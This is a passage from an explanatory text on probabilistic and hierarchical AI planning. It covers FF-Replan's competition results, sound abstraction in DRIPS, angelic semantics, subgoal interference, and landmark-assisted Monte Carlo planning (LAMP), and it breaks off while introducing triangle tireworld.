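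Minimising these costs finds the plan most likely to succeed if each plan can succeed in only one way, as when every step has to go as intended. Otherwise, the planner should add up, for each plan, the probabilities of all the paths that reach the goal.

Suppose the person in debt can apply either to one employer, who hires 50% of applicants, or to an agency that places 30% of its candidates with each of three employers and fails to place the remaining 10%. The person has time for only one application, and any of the jobs would pay off the debt.

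| | Likeliest path | Cost of that path (−ln p) | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single employer | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Agency | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.9 |

A planner that looks for the most likely path applies to the single employer, although the agency is far more likely to find the person a job. The gap between the agency's total chance of success and that of its most likely path can be even larger when success is spread over more paths. An agency that placed 1% of its candidates with each of 95 employers would find jobs for 95% of them, but its most likely path would have a probability of only 0.01.

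Complete paths are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add, but separate reasons for success may overlap. The student who asked two professors for letters had a 0.8 chance of getting each one. Adding these gives 1.6, which can't be the probability of getting at least one letter; the sum is too high because it counts the cases where both arrive twice.

A planner that considers only the most likely path also has no reason to prepare for failure. Domshlak and Hoffmann describe a robot that tries to carry a block to another room. It succeeds with probability 0.7, arrives without the block with probability 0.2, and doesn't move with probability 0.1. Suppose the robot can't observe the result, and it returns to the starting room and tries again. If the first attempt worked, the second doesn't affect the block. If the first failed, the robot has another 0.7 chance of success. The three successful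 paths have probabilities of 0.7, 0.14 and 0.07, which add up to 0.91. But the most likely path has a probability of 0.7 with or without the second attempt, so this planner would assign no value to trying again.

Calculating the total takes more work. In a Markov model, Boutilier and colleagues find the probabilities of the states after several steps by multiplying the tables of transition probabilities, which adds up every route into each state. The planner must therefore keep track of all the states it might be in. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) study the search for a policy with the highest total probability of reaching the goal, which is important when the agent can't rule out dead ends.

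### FF-Replan in the planning competitions

A planner can avoid much of this work by planning as if it could choose the outcomes of its actions, and replanning whenever an outcome differs from the plan. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that removes the probabilities from a problem and gives the resulting deterministic problem to FF, a fast classical planner. It follows FF's plan until it reaches an unexpected state, then runs FF again from there.

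The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF can choose whichever outcome suits the plan, however unlikely. Neither version compares the probabilities of whole paths.

The single-outcome version won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, where each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues later tested the all-outcomes version on the same problems and found that it did better overall. In one travel problem, each flight takes effect only after a further action works, and that action usually fails. The single-outcome version ignored the unlikely outcome in which that action works and failed on all 30 attempts, while the all-outcomes version kept trying the action until it worked and succeeded on all 30.

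FF-Replan did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on that competition's problems. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Type of problem | Dead ends? | All outcomes | Single outcome | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 86 | 77 | 100 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Random | No | 100 | 73 | 65 |
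| Zeno travel | No | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | Yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82 | 69 | 91 |

The all-outcomes version succeeded on 77% of attempts, averaged over the nine types of problem, compared with 54% for FPG, the official winner. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to FF's speed, and say that most of the competition problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The exploding-blocks problems were much easier than in 2004, and many of the Tireworld problems didn't require a careful choice of route. On others that did, FF-Replan seems to have avoided flat tyres by luck.

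FF-Replan's weakness was clearer in 2004. In one problem, a car could take a route with spare tyres or one without, and a flat tyre with no spare was a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination on 7 of 30 attempts, while the best entrant reached it on all 30. The single-outcome version ignored the possibility of a flat tyre, and the all-outcomes version planned as if it could choose not to have one. The later triangle tireworld problem exploits the same weakness.

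### When replanning is not enough

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) calls a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner loses important information by removing the probabilities, and sets out conditions under which this happens. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a blog post by treszkai (2018), explains the conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, and both actions must leave some chance of success. If one of them made success impossible, even a planner without probabilities would avoid it.

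Little and Thiébaux's simplest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The single-outcome method keeps only the more likely outcome, a successful descent, so it picks climbing down. The all-outcomes method also picks climbing down if it looks for the shortest plan. With logarithmic costs, climbing down without the ladder has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner picks calling for help.

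The costs work here because each choice has only one path to the goal. In the example with the employers, the costs still lead to the wrong choice, and replanning can't correct it because there is no time for a second application. If the person could keep applying, choosing the single employer first would delay success but not prevent it. This is why dead ends are so important in the criticism of FF-Replan.

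FF-Replan can be inefficient even on problems without dead ends. On the 2006 Blocksworld problems, its successful attempts took 73 actions on average, compared with 37 for FOALP, an entrant that succeeded every time. If time or money matters, a planner may therefore need the probabilities even when every mistake is reversible.

Jiménez and colleagues tested how much logarithmic costs help when the agent can also replan. They ran the same planner on six types of problem, once with the costs and once looking for any plan as fast as possible. Using the costs generally reduced the number of actions needed, in some cases by a factor of ten, and usually led to more successes. On the Zeno travel problems it led to fewer successes, because finding a low-cost plan took too much of the available time.

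Yoon and colleagues suggest two ways to account for the probabilities while still using a fast deterministic planner. In one, hindsight optimisation, the planner draws a random set of future outcomes and finds a plan that works for them. It repeats this many times and chooses the most frequent first action. This can still go wrong, because each plan relies on knowing the future. In 60% of the futures drawn for the climber, the descent is safe and is the quickest way down, so the planner most often recommends climbing down alone.

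The other method, policy rollout, avoids this mistake. For each available action, the planner simulates taking it and then lets FF-Replan choose the remaining actions without knowing their outcomes. It does this repeatedly and averages the number of steps, stopping any run that reaches a fixed limit. If climbing down takes one step, getting help takes two and the limit is 100, then climbing down alone averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6 steps, so the planner calls for help. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 exploding-blocks problems and found it did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

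## Planning with abstract actions without discarding the best plan

A planner that works through subgoals looks at only a small part of the space of possible plans. It may accept a bad plan, miss a good one, or stop at a plan that works when a better one exists. Planning researchers have a term for avoiding each of these mistakes:

- A planner is sound if every plan it accepts is as good, under the model, as the planner claims.
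- It is complete if it finds an acceptable plan whenever one exists.
- It is optimal if no other plan open to it has a higher expected utility than the one it returns.

A planner can have one of these properties without the others. A program that always reported failure would be sound, because it would never accept a plan, but it wouldn't be complete. BURIDAN is sound, but it isn't optimal, because it returns the first plan that meets the required probability even if a better one exists.

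### Accepting a plan and discarding one

Soundness is the easiest of the three to guarantee. C-BURIDAN assesses each whole plan before accepting it, so a misleading subgoal can waste time but can't make it accept a bad plan. This holds even if the subgoals are guesses, as long as the model used in the assessment is correct.

The assessment can be inexact as long as it never overestimates a plan. When BURIDAN counts only the successes recorded in causal links, it underestimates some good plans, but any plan that passes is still good enough.

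Discarding plans is harder, because a planner saves the most time by discarding plans it hasn't finished. The person in debt might rule out moving abroad before working out which country to move to or what job to do there. To be sure this doesn't rule out the best plan, they need an upper limit on how good any plan that involves moving abroad could be. Assessing finished plans one at a time doesn't provide this limit.

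### How much subgoals can save

Chan calculates how much time a planner can save in the best case. Suppose that b actions are available in every state and that the goal is d steps away. A breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, has to consider about b^d sequences. Now suppose the planner knows k subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, and that each is d/k steps from the one before. It can search for a way to the first subgoal, then search from there for a way to the second, and so on, which takes about k × b^(d/k) sequences. With b = 3, d = 12 and k = 4,

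3¹² = 531,441 and 4 × 3³ = 108

This calculation assumes that the planner already has the right subgoals in the right order, that finding them took no time, and that they are evenly spaced. If the four subgoals came after 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps, the planner would search 729 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 756 sequences. If they came after 9, 10, 11 and 12 steps, it would search 19,692. The longest stretch accounts for nearly all of the sequences, so subgoals close to the goal save little if the first of them is still many steps from the start.

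The strongest assumption is that the next subgoal is always d/k steps away, no matter how the planner reached the previous one. Suppose instead that there are three ways to reach each of the first three subgoals, and that only one of the 27 combinations leads to the goal. In the worst case, the planner has to search from 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 starting points and consider 40 × 27 = 1,080 sequences. If all 27 sequences of three actions reached the next subgoal, the planner would have to consider up to 551,880 sequences, about as many as without subgoals.

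A planner can avoid this extra work by never going back, but then it is no longer complete. Chan describes two ways it can fail. The agent may reach a subgoal in a state from which it can't reach the next subgoal but can still reach the goal. The planner can then ignore the remaining subgoals and plan directly for the goal, a remedy Chan takes from earlier work on classical planning. The agent may also reach a subgoal in a state from which it can't reach the goal at all, and then the planner can't recover without going back.

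Even if the planner succeeds, the plan may not be the best one. Suppose the person in debt can take a six-month course that few employers recognise, followed by an 18-month search for a job, or a twelve-month course followed by a three-month search. A planner that minimised the time to the first subgoal would choose the shorter course, and the person would get a job after 24 months instead of 15.

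When actions can fail, the planner also needs more than one route to each subgoal. The agent could be in any of several states after reaching the previous subgoal, so the planner needs a policy that works from all of them.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

A planner can leave open how it will reach a subgoal by using an abstract action. For example, "travel to the city" stands for several concrete actions, such as taking the train and taking the bus. The planner can then compare abstract plans first and fill in the details of only the promising ones. Doan and Haddawy (1996), in *Sound Abstraction of Probabilistic Actions in The Constraint Mass Assignment Framework*, work out what conditions an abstract action's predictions must meet for the planner to do this without discarding the best plan.

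They represent what a planner knows about a situation w by a set of probability distributions over states. For a concrete plan, exec(pᵢ, w) is the set of distributions that could result from carrying it out. For an abstract plan, project(p, w) is the set that the planner predicts. The abstraction is sound if, for every situation w, every abstract plan p and every concrete version pᵢ of it,

project(p, w) ⊇ exec(pᵢ, w)

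In words, the prediction for an abstract plan has to include everything that could result from any of its concrete versions.

Suppose the train costs 30 and arrives on time with probability 0.9, while the bus costs 10 and arrives on time with probability 0.7. A sound prediction for "travel to the city" must include both probabilities, so predicting only their average, 0.8, would be unsound.

Doan and Haddawy prove that no single distribution can do the job. Suppose that two actions, a₁ and a₂, have different results in situation w, and let a* be an abstract action that stands for both. By the definition of soundness,

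project(a*, w) ⊇ exec(a₁, w) and project(a*, w) ⊇ exec(a₂, w)

Since the two results differ, project(a*, w) must contain at least two distributions. Most probabilistic planners of the time, including BURIDAN, described every situation with a single distribution, so they couldn't represent this prediction. Doan and Haddawy had earlier built abstract actions within the same framework, but a planner could predict the result of only one such action, because the next action in the sequence had no single distribution to start from.

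They solve this by describing a situation with a tree whose branches have ranges of probability. After "travel to the city", one branch stands for arriving on time, with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and the other for arriving late, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The tree represents every way of choosing probabilities from these ranges that add up to 1. A branch can end in a set of states, so the tree can also record that the trip cost between 10 and 30.

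To build an abstract action from two alternatives, the planner pairs the outcomes of one with the outcomes of the other. For each pair, it keeps the lowest and highest probabilities and describes the effect loosely enough to cover both. Doan and Haddawy give similar rules for treating a sequence of actions as a single action and for merging several outcomes of one action. They prove that all three kinds of abstraction are sound.

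### Discarding plans by their range of expected utility

Since an abstract plan leads to a set of distributions, it has a range of expected utilities. Ha and Haddawy (1996), in *Theoretical Foundations for Abstraction-Based Probabilistic Planning*, show how to calculate the limits of this range. The planner first gives every branch its lowest possible probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the best outcomes to find the upper limit and with the worst to find the lower limit.

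Suppose that arriving on time is worth 100, arriving late is worth 20, and the planner subtracts the cost of the trip. The two branches have probabilities of at least 0.7 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 to distribute between them.

| | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 30 | 62 |
| Bus | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 | 66 |
| "Travel to the city", upper limit | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 10 | 82 |
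| "Travel to the city", lower limit | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 30 | 46 |

The planner DRIPS, which Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin (1995), in *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe, uses these ranges to search for the best plan. A user supplies a network showing which concrete actions each abstract action stands for. DRIPS starts with one very abstract plan that covers all the possibilities, and then repeats two steps:

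1. It picks an abstract plan and replaces one of the abstract actions in it with each of the more specific versions. This produces several new plans, each with its own range of expected utility.
2. It discards any plan whose upper limit is below the lower limit of some other plan.

For example, DRIPS would discard a plan with the range [40, 70] if another had the range [75, 90]. Every version of the first plan is worth at most 70, and every version of the second is worth at least 75, so the best plan can't be a version of the first. If the first range were [40, 80], the ranges would overlap, and DRIPS would have to make one of the plans more specific before it could discard either. This is much like PYRRHUS's rule for unfinished plans, but it also works when the effects of actions are uncertain.

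A planner that described each group of plans by its average value could discard the best plan. Suppose one group contains two plans, worth 10 and 90, and the only alternative is a plan that is sure to be worth 60. The group's average is 50, so the planner would discard the group and choose the plan worth 60. DRIPS would give the group the range [10, 90], which includes 60, so it would examine the plans in the group and find the one worth 90. Averaging is right for outcomes decided by chance, but the agent can choose which plan in a group to carry out.

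DRIPS discards a plan only when it can prove that another is better, so it always finds the best plan if it runs to the end. If a user stops it early, the remaining candidates still include the best plan. This guarantee covers only the plans in the user's network and depends on the model's probabilities and utilities.

The order in which DRIPS refines plans affects how long planning takes, but not the result. Haddawy and colleagues always refine the plan with the highest upper limit. No other plan's lower limit can ever exceed that upper limit, so DRIPS can't discard the plan without refining it. Choosing which action in the plan to make specific is harder. One of their methods estimates how far each choice could lower the plan's upper limit, and divides this by the number of new plans DRIPS would have to evaluate.

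They tested DRIPS on the problem of diagnosing and treating suspected blood clots in the deep veins of the leg. The model contained 6,206 concrete plans, which allowed up to four tests, waiting periods between them, and treatment that could depend on the results. DRIPS found the best plan after evaluating 655 plans, including abstract ones, and a separate decision-tree algorithm confirmed the answer. DRIPS was faster than that algorithm for every cost of a death that they tried, and in the most extreme case took 15% as long. It also uncovered an error in the published study that had supplied the data. On a smaller problem about foot infections in diabetic patients, it evaluated 13 of 258 plans.

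These are good results, but both problems have families of similar tests and treatments that are easy to group. Haddawy and colleagues also say that describing the abstract actions was laborious. Some of the saving doesn't require abstract actions. They report that checking for stochastic dominance, which can show that one plan is better than another without calculating the expected utility of either, reduced the 6,206 plans to 232 before DRIPS started.

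### Abstract plans with no working version

A planner that only needs to find a plan that works can use abstract actions that meet weaker conditions. It can safely commit to an abstract plan that seems to solve the problem, and then fill in the details, if the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang analysed in 1994. This property means that whenever an abstract plan solves the abstract version of the problem, at least one concrete version of the plan solves the full problem. The planner may still have to try several ways of filling in the details, but it never has to look for another abstract plan.

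The property often fails when the abstract version leaves something out. Suppose a person with 40 in cash has to travel to the city and pay an exam fee there. If the abstract version ignores money, "travel to the city, then pay the fee" looks like a solution. The train leaves the person with 10 and the bus with 30. If the fee is 25, the plan works only if the person takes the bus. If the fee is 35, the plan fails either way, and a planner that had committed to it could not find a way to carry it out.

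In *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, Wolfe, Marthi and Russell describe a robot that tidies a room. It has to decide which object to put away next, where to position its base, how to grasp the object and how to move its arm. A planner could make these decisions in order, from the most general to the most detailed, but they depend on one another. If the robot parks where its arm can't reach the object, no choice of grasp will help. Wolfe and colleagues point out that even when a plan made this way works, there is no limit to how much worse it can be than the best plan.

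The downward refinement property guarantees only that some version of the abstract plan works, so it doesn't solve this second problem. It also doesn't make the planner complete. That requires every problem with a concrete solution to have an abstract one too; otherwise, the planner may find no abstract plan to start from.

### Angelic semantics

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a way to describe abstract actions that ensures both properties. They describe an abstract action by its reachable set, which contains every state the agent could bring about by some concrete version of the action. An abstract plan counts as a solution if its reachable set includes at least one goal state. They call this semantics "angelic" because the agent makes the open choices itself, in its own interest.

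In the example, the reachable set of "travel to the city" contains two states, being in the city with 10 and being there with 30. The abstract plan is a solution if the fee is 25, because the set includes the state with 30, but not if the fee is 35. A planner that required every concrete version to work would wrongly reject the plan at a fee of 25, and one that ignored money would wrongly accept it at 35. Under the angelic definition, an abstract plan is a solution exactly when at least one of its concrete versions is, so downward refinement and its converse both hold automatically.

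Reachable sets are often too large to calculate exactly, so the planner uses two approximations. An optimistic description includes every state the agent can reach, and perhaps some that it can't. A pessimistic description includes only states the agent can certainly reach, but may leave some out. Suppose the optimistic description of the journey is "in the city with at most 30", and the pessimistic one lists only the state that results from taking the train, "in the city with 10".

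| Exam fee | Can the agent pay, by the optimistic description? | Can the agent pay, by the pessimistic description? | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | No | No | Discards the plan and all its versions |
| 25 | Yes | No | Makes the plan more specific |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Commits to the plan |

Once the planner has committed to a plan, it can work backward, picking a final state where the agent has achieved the goal, then a state from which the last abstract action is guaranteed to be able to reach it, and so on back to the start. Each abstract action becomes a separate, small problem with a known beginning and end. When the fee is 5, one of these problems is to get from home to being in the city with 10. The states in between act as subgoals, so the planner gets much of the saving from short searches without the risk that one subgoal will put the next out of reach.

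Marthi, Russell and Wolfe first published this approach in 2007 and added costs in 2008. The optimistic description then also gives a lower bound on cost, and the pessimistic description gives an upper bound. If the upper bound for one abstract plan is no higher than the lower bound for every other, the planner can establish that the best plan is a version of that one before working out any details. They also developed an algorithm for agents that have to act before they have finished planning. Because abstract plans are much shorter than concrete ones, this algorithm can look much further ahead in the same time.

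The Berkeley thesis *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* develops the approach further. Its example of a long-term goal is earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. The thesis presents an algorithm that can find "hierarchically optimal" plans, meaning the best plans the hierarchy allows, exponentially faster than earlier algorithms. If the person could cycle to the city for free but the hierarchy listed only the train and the bus, the planner would recommend the bus, and that plan would still be hierarchically optimal.

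A pessimistic description could also let the planner discard plans that the lower limits in DRIPS would not. For the two plans worth 10 and 90, DRIPS uses a lower limit of 10, because the limit has to hold for every plan in the group. But the planner only needs one better plan in the group to discard the plan worth 60. A pessimistic description could record that such a plan exists, because it describes what the agent can achieve with the best choice available.

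The angelic results assume that each concrete action has a deterministic effect. If effects are uncertain, the state that follows an abstract action depends both on which concrete version the agent chooses and on chance. A planner that put all the possible states into one reachable set would plan as if the agent could also choose the outcomes that chance decides, which is the mistake the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan makes. Doan and Haddawy's sets of distributions avoid this mistake because the agent's choice determines only the distribution, and chance determines which of its states occurs.

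### The price of wide ranges

Sound abstraction never discards the best plan, but it may discard few other plans. The upper limit of 82 for "travel to the city" assumes the punctuality of the train and the price of the bus, which neither real journey combines. The better of the two is worth only 66. If the person could do their business by video call instead, at a value of 70, the call would be better than either journey. But because the upper limit for the trip is above 70, the planner would have to examine both journeys before it could discard the trip.

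The ranges also widen as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has five abstract steps, all of which have to work, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, whatever happened in earlier steps. The whole plan succeeds with a probability between 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Finding out that the first step has a probability of exactly 0.9 raises the lower limit only to about 0.22. If the plans' ranges always overlap, the planner has to evaluate every concrete plan as well as the abstract ones, which takes longer than planning without abstraction.

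Narrower ranges take more calculation. Ha and Haddawy compare several rules for predicting the result of an abstract action. One follows each possible state separately, and another follows groups of states. If an action has three branches and each leads to a set of four states, the first rule multiplies the number of cases by 12 at every step, and the second multiplies it by 3. From a single case, a five-step plan would produce 248,832 cases under the first rule and 243 under the second. Both rules are sound, but the second includes more distributions that no concrete plan could produce, so its ranges can be wider.

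It helps to group actions with similar effects. Grouping trips with two bus companies whose fares differ slightly gives a much tighter abstract action than grouping a bus trip with a train trip. Haddawy and colleagues suggest grouping actions that differ only in a feature with little influence on utility. But neither Doan and Haddawy nor Ha and Haddawy could say in general how much precision a given abstraction would lose, and both leave this for further work.

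A planner can also relax the guarantee of keeping the best plan. For example, if it already has a plan worth at least 75, it could discard any group of plans with an upper limit of 80 or less. It might then miss the best plan, but by no more than 5. Other methods of abstraction simplify the problem itself, for instance by leaving out variables that seem unimportant. Doan and Haddawy note that the loss from these methods sometimes has a known limit too.

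## Subgoals that interfere with one another

A planner that works on one subgoal at a time saves the most effort when it never has to return to an earlier one. Sometimes it has to, because achieving one subgoal undoes another. For example, the person in debt might build up an emergency fund and then have to spend it on tuition. Even when nothing is undone, the agent may achieve a subgoal in a way that makes the next one harder to achieve, as when the person takes a course that few employers recognise.

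### Serialisable subgoals

Brafman and Domshlak's *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* gives Richard Korf's 1987 definition of serialisable subgoals. A set of subgoals is serialisable if there is an order in which the agent can always achieve them one at a time without undoing any it has already achieved.

The Sussman anomaly is the best-known example of subgoals that are not serialisable. It has three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

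Suppose the agent starts with the subgoal "A on B":

1. It moves C to the table, which frees A.
2. It moves A onto B, which achieves the subgoal.
3. It now needs to move B onto C, but A is on top of B. It has to take A off again.

Suppose it starts with "B on C" instead:

1. It moves B onto C, which achieves the subgoal in one move. The stack is now B on C on A.
2. It now needs to move A onto B, but A is at the bottom of the stack. It has to take B off C again.

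The shortest solution is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves are for "A on B", and the middle one is for "B on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next can't find this sequence. BURIDAN's method can, because it can place a step for one subgoal between two steps for another when that removes a threat.

Adding a subgoal also solves the problem. If the agent first makes sure that nothing is on top of A, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything. Whether subgoals interfere therefore depends on which ones the agent chooses as well as on the planning problem.

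### How dependencies affect the order

Moving a block changes several facts at once. Brafman and Domshlak study simpler problems, in which each action changes only one variable and always works. One of their examples is a set of valves in a spacecraft's engine. To open a valve, the agent needs the valve's driver set to "open" and a safety unit set to "safe". To set the driver, it needs two switches in the right positions.

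They represent these requirements with a graph. An arrow runs from p to q if some action that changes q requires p to have a particular value and leaves p unchanged. For the valves, arrows run from the switches to the driver, and from the driver and the safety unit to the valve.

Planning researchers call this a causal graph, but it differs from the probabilistic causal models described earlier. In those models, an arrow from the safety unit to the valve would mean that setting the unit can change the probability that the valve is open. In the planning graph, the arrow means only that the unit's setting affects what the agent can do to the valve, so setting the unit to "safe" leaves a closed valve closed.

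The planning graph also contains no probabilities, and it can have cycles. In an airlock, for example, each door opens only when the other is shut, so arrows run in both directions between the doors. A probabilistic model would avoid the cycle by having separate variables for each moment and for the agent's actions. Boutilier and colleagues use graphs of this kind, with arrows from earlier states to later ones.

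If the planning graph has no cycles and the agent can reverse every action, it can achieve its subgoals in order, starting with the variables furthest downstream. It should set the valve first, then the driver, then the switches. If it put the switches in their final positions first, it might have to move them again to operate the driver. Burton, a planner that Williams and Nayak developed for spacecraft engines, orders its subgoals this way.

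Ordering subgoals takes more care when some actions are irreversible. Suppose, for example, that valve 1 opens only when the power is on, valve 2 opens only when it is off, and the agent can switch the power off but not on again. The graph is simple, with one arrow from the power to each valve, but if the agent opens valve 2 first, it can never open valve 1.

Brafman and Domshlak show how the difficulty of planning depends on the shape of the graph:

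| Shape of the graph | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exactly one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a fixed limit on the arrows into each variable | A planner can find a plan, or show that there is none, in polynomial time |
| At most one directed path from any variable to any other | Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case |
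| No cycles, but any number of paths | Even the shortest plan can be exponentially long |

Two valves that share a safety unit but have separate drivers belong in the first row. If they also shared a driver, two paths would connect the valves, one through the driver and one through the safety unit, and the guarantee of a fast solution would no longer apply.

A row of switches shows how a plan can become exponentially long. All the switches start off, and the goal is for only the last one to be on. The agent can flip the first switch at any time. It can flip any other switch only if the one just before it is on and all the earlier ones are off. With three switches, writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the shortest plan is

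000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001

This takes seven moves. With n switches it takes 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for 20 switches.

The subgoals in this example are serialisable. The agent can turn the third switch on in four moves, turn the second off in two more, and turn the first off in one, without undoing any subgoal it has achieved. The plan is long because the agent has to keep changing the early switches to operate the later ones. Brafman and Domshlak prove that, if the graph has no cycles, a variable never needs to change more times than one plus the number of directed paths that start from it. Three paths start from the first switch, so its limit is four changes, and it changes four times in this plan.

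Daniel Weld suggested that when the graph has no cycles, the right order is obvious and the agent can achieve the subgoals very quickly, because it never has to backtrack between them. Brafman and Domshlak conclude that the order is rarely obvious, and the switches show that knowing it may not be enough. Brafman and Domshlak's hardness results also apply to planning under uncertainty, because actions that always work are a special case of actions that may fail. The same reasoning doesn't extend their fast algorithm to planning under uncertainty.

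### Landmarks when actions can fail

One way to find subgoals is to look for landmarks, which are conditions the agent must meet to reach its goal. In the Sussman anomaly, "nothing on top of A" is a landmark because the agent has to pick up A at some point.

Chan extends the definition of a landmark to actions with uncertain effects. A landmark must then hold at some time in every history that ends at the goal, whatever policy the agent follows.

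Deciding whether an arbitrary condition is a landmark can be as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, but there are fast methods that find some of the landmarks in problems without uncertainty. Chan proves that a planner can use these methods on the all-outcomes determinisation, the simplified problem that the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan solves. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any history that reaches the goal. Each state in it is a possible outcome of the action the agent took in the state before.
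2. For each of those outcomes, the determinisation has an action that produces it with certainty. Together, these actions form a plan that passes through the same states and reaches the goal.
3. A landmark of the determinisation is true at some time in every plan that reaches the goal, including this one. It is therefore true at some time in the original history.

The same argument shows that if one landmark always comes before another in the determinisation, it also does so in the original problem.

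Treating unlikely outcomes as certain sometimes caused FF-Replan to plan badly, but it does no harm here, because a landmark must be true in every history that could succeed, however unlikely. But keeping only the most likely outcome of each action could produce false landmarks. Suppose someone can reach a roof by ladder or by a jump that works 20% of the time. Ignoring successful jumps would make the ladder look like a landmark, even though the jump can also succeed.

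### Reaching a landmark in the wrong state

A landmark is necessary for success, but achieving it may not make success more likely, because the agent may achieve it in the wrong state.

Suppose a hiker can climb to a summit by either of two one-way paths. The eastern path passes a spring and then a hut, and the western path passes a hut and then a spring. Being at a spring and being at a hut are both landmarks. A planner that has chosen the order "hut, then spring" could send the hiker up the eastern path to the hut. The hiker passes a spring on the way, but the planner doesn't count it because it came before the hut. There is no other spring ahead, so the hiker can't reach the next landmark, even though the summit is still reachable.

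If the only path out of the hut had been washed away, reaching the hut would achieve a landmark but lead to a dead end, because the summit would be unreachable from there.

The best order for the hiker's two landmarks depends on the path. Chan notes that when actions have uncertain outcomes, the best order can also depend on how earlier actions turn out. There is a best order if the planner first fixes, for each landmark, a policy that is certain to achieve it from any state, but such policies may not exist.

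### Balancing the next landmark against the goal

Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, try to get the benefit of landmarks without committing to them completely. Their planner, LAMP, is based on a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search called UCT. Before each action, UCT simulates many possible continuations, known as rollouts, and uses the results to estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. During a rollout, it chooses the action with the highest value of

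Q(s, a) + C × √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of times it has visited the state and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. The second term is larger for actions it has tried less often, and the constant C determines how much it explores.

LAMP keeps one set of estimates for the goal, Q_g, and another for the current landmark, Q_φ. It takes the action with the highest value of

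θ × Q_φ(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q_g(s, a)

LAMP plans only toward the goal when the weight θ is 0, which makes it the same as standard UCT, and only toward the landmark when θ is 1. It uses a third set of estimates to help select the next landmark.

Chan and colleagues give an example in which the agent can reach a landmark in one step or two, but the two-step route leads to a shorter solution overall.

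| First action | Value for the landmark | Value for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the two-step route | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One-step route | 1 | 1/8 |

The weighted values are equal when θ is 1/5. Below that, LAMP takes the two-step route, and above it, the one-step route.

They tested LAMP on 58 problems, half of them with dead ends, using weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and between 5 and 5,000 rollouts. They ran each setting 75 times and stopped any run after 200 actions. LAMP did significantly better than standard UCT on 25 of the 29 problems without dead ends, but on only 11 of the 29 with them. Its advantage on these problems was not significant at every number of rollouts. When each number of rollouts is counted separately, LAMP did significantly better in 172 of 290 comparisons without dead ends and 42 of 290 with them.

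The table gives the average number of actions and the success rate for three of the problems. A failed run counts as 200 actions, and the success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Problem | Rollouts | θ = 0 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, cost | 100 | 113.4 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 72.0 |
| Blocks, cost | 5,000 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
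| Exploding blocks, success | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Triangle tireworld, success | 5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Triangle tireworld, success | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the blocks problem, landmarks helped most when the planner ran few rollouts. With 100 rollouts, a weight of 0.2 reduced the average cost from 113.4 to 42.1. With 5,000, standard UCT did almost as well as LAMP, which is expected because UCT's choices approach the best ones as the number of rollouts grows. But landmarks don't always make a large problem manageable. In another blocks problem, with 26 landmarks, neither standard UCT nor LAMP reached the goal in any run.

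The exploding-blocks problem shows the danger of ignoring the goal completely. A block can detonate when the agent puts it down, which may make the goal unreachable. The success rates in the table come from Chan's dissertation. The 2025 paper has somewhat different figures for the same problem, but its success rate at a weight of 1 is also very low (0.16, compared with 0.48 for standard UCT).

### Why landmarks fail in triangle tireworld

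In triangle tireworld, a car has to cross a triangular network of one-way roads. Each move carries a 50% chance of a flat tyre, and only some locations have spares. In the version in the table, the car starts at location 1 and has to reach location 15. The only safe way to get there is to go to location 9 first.

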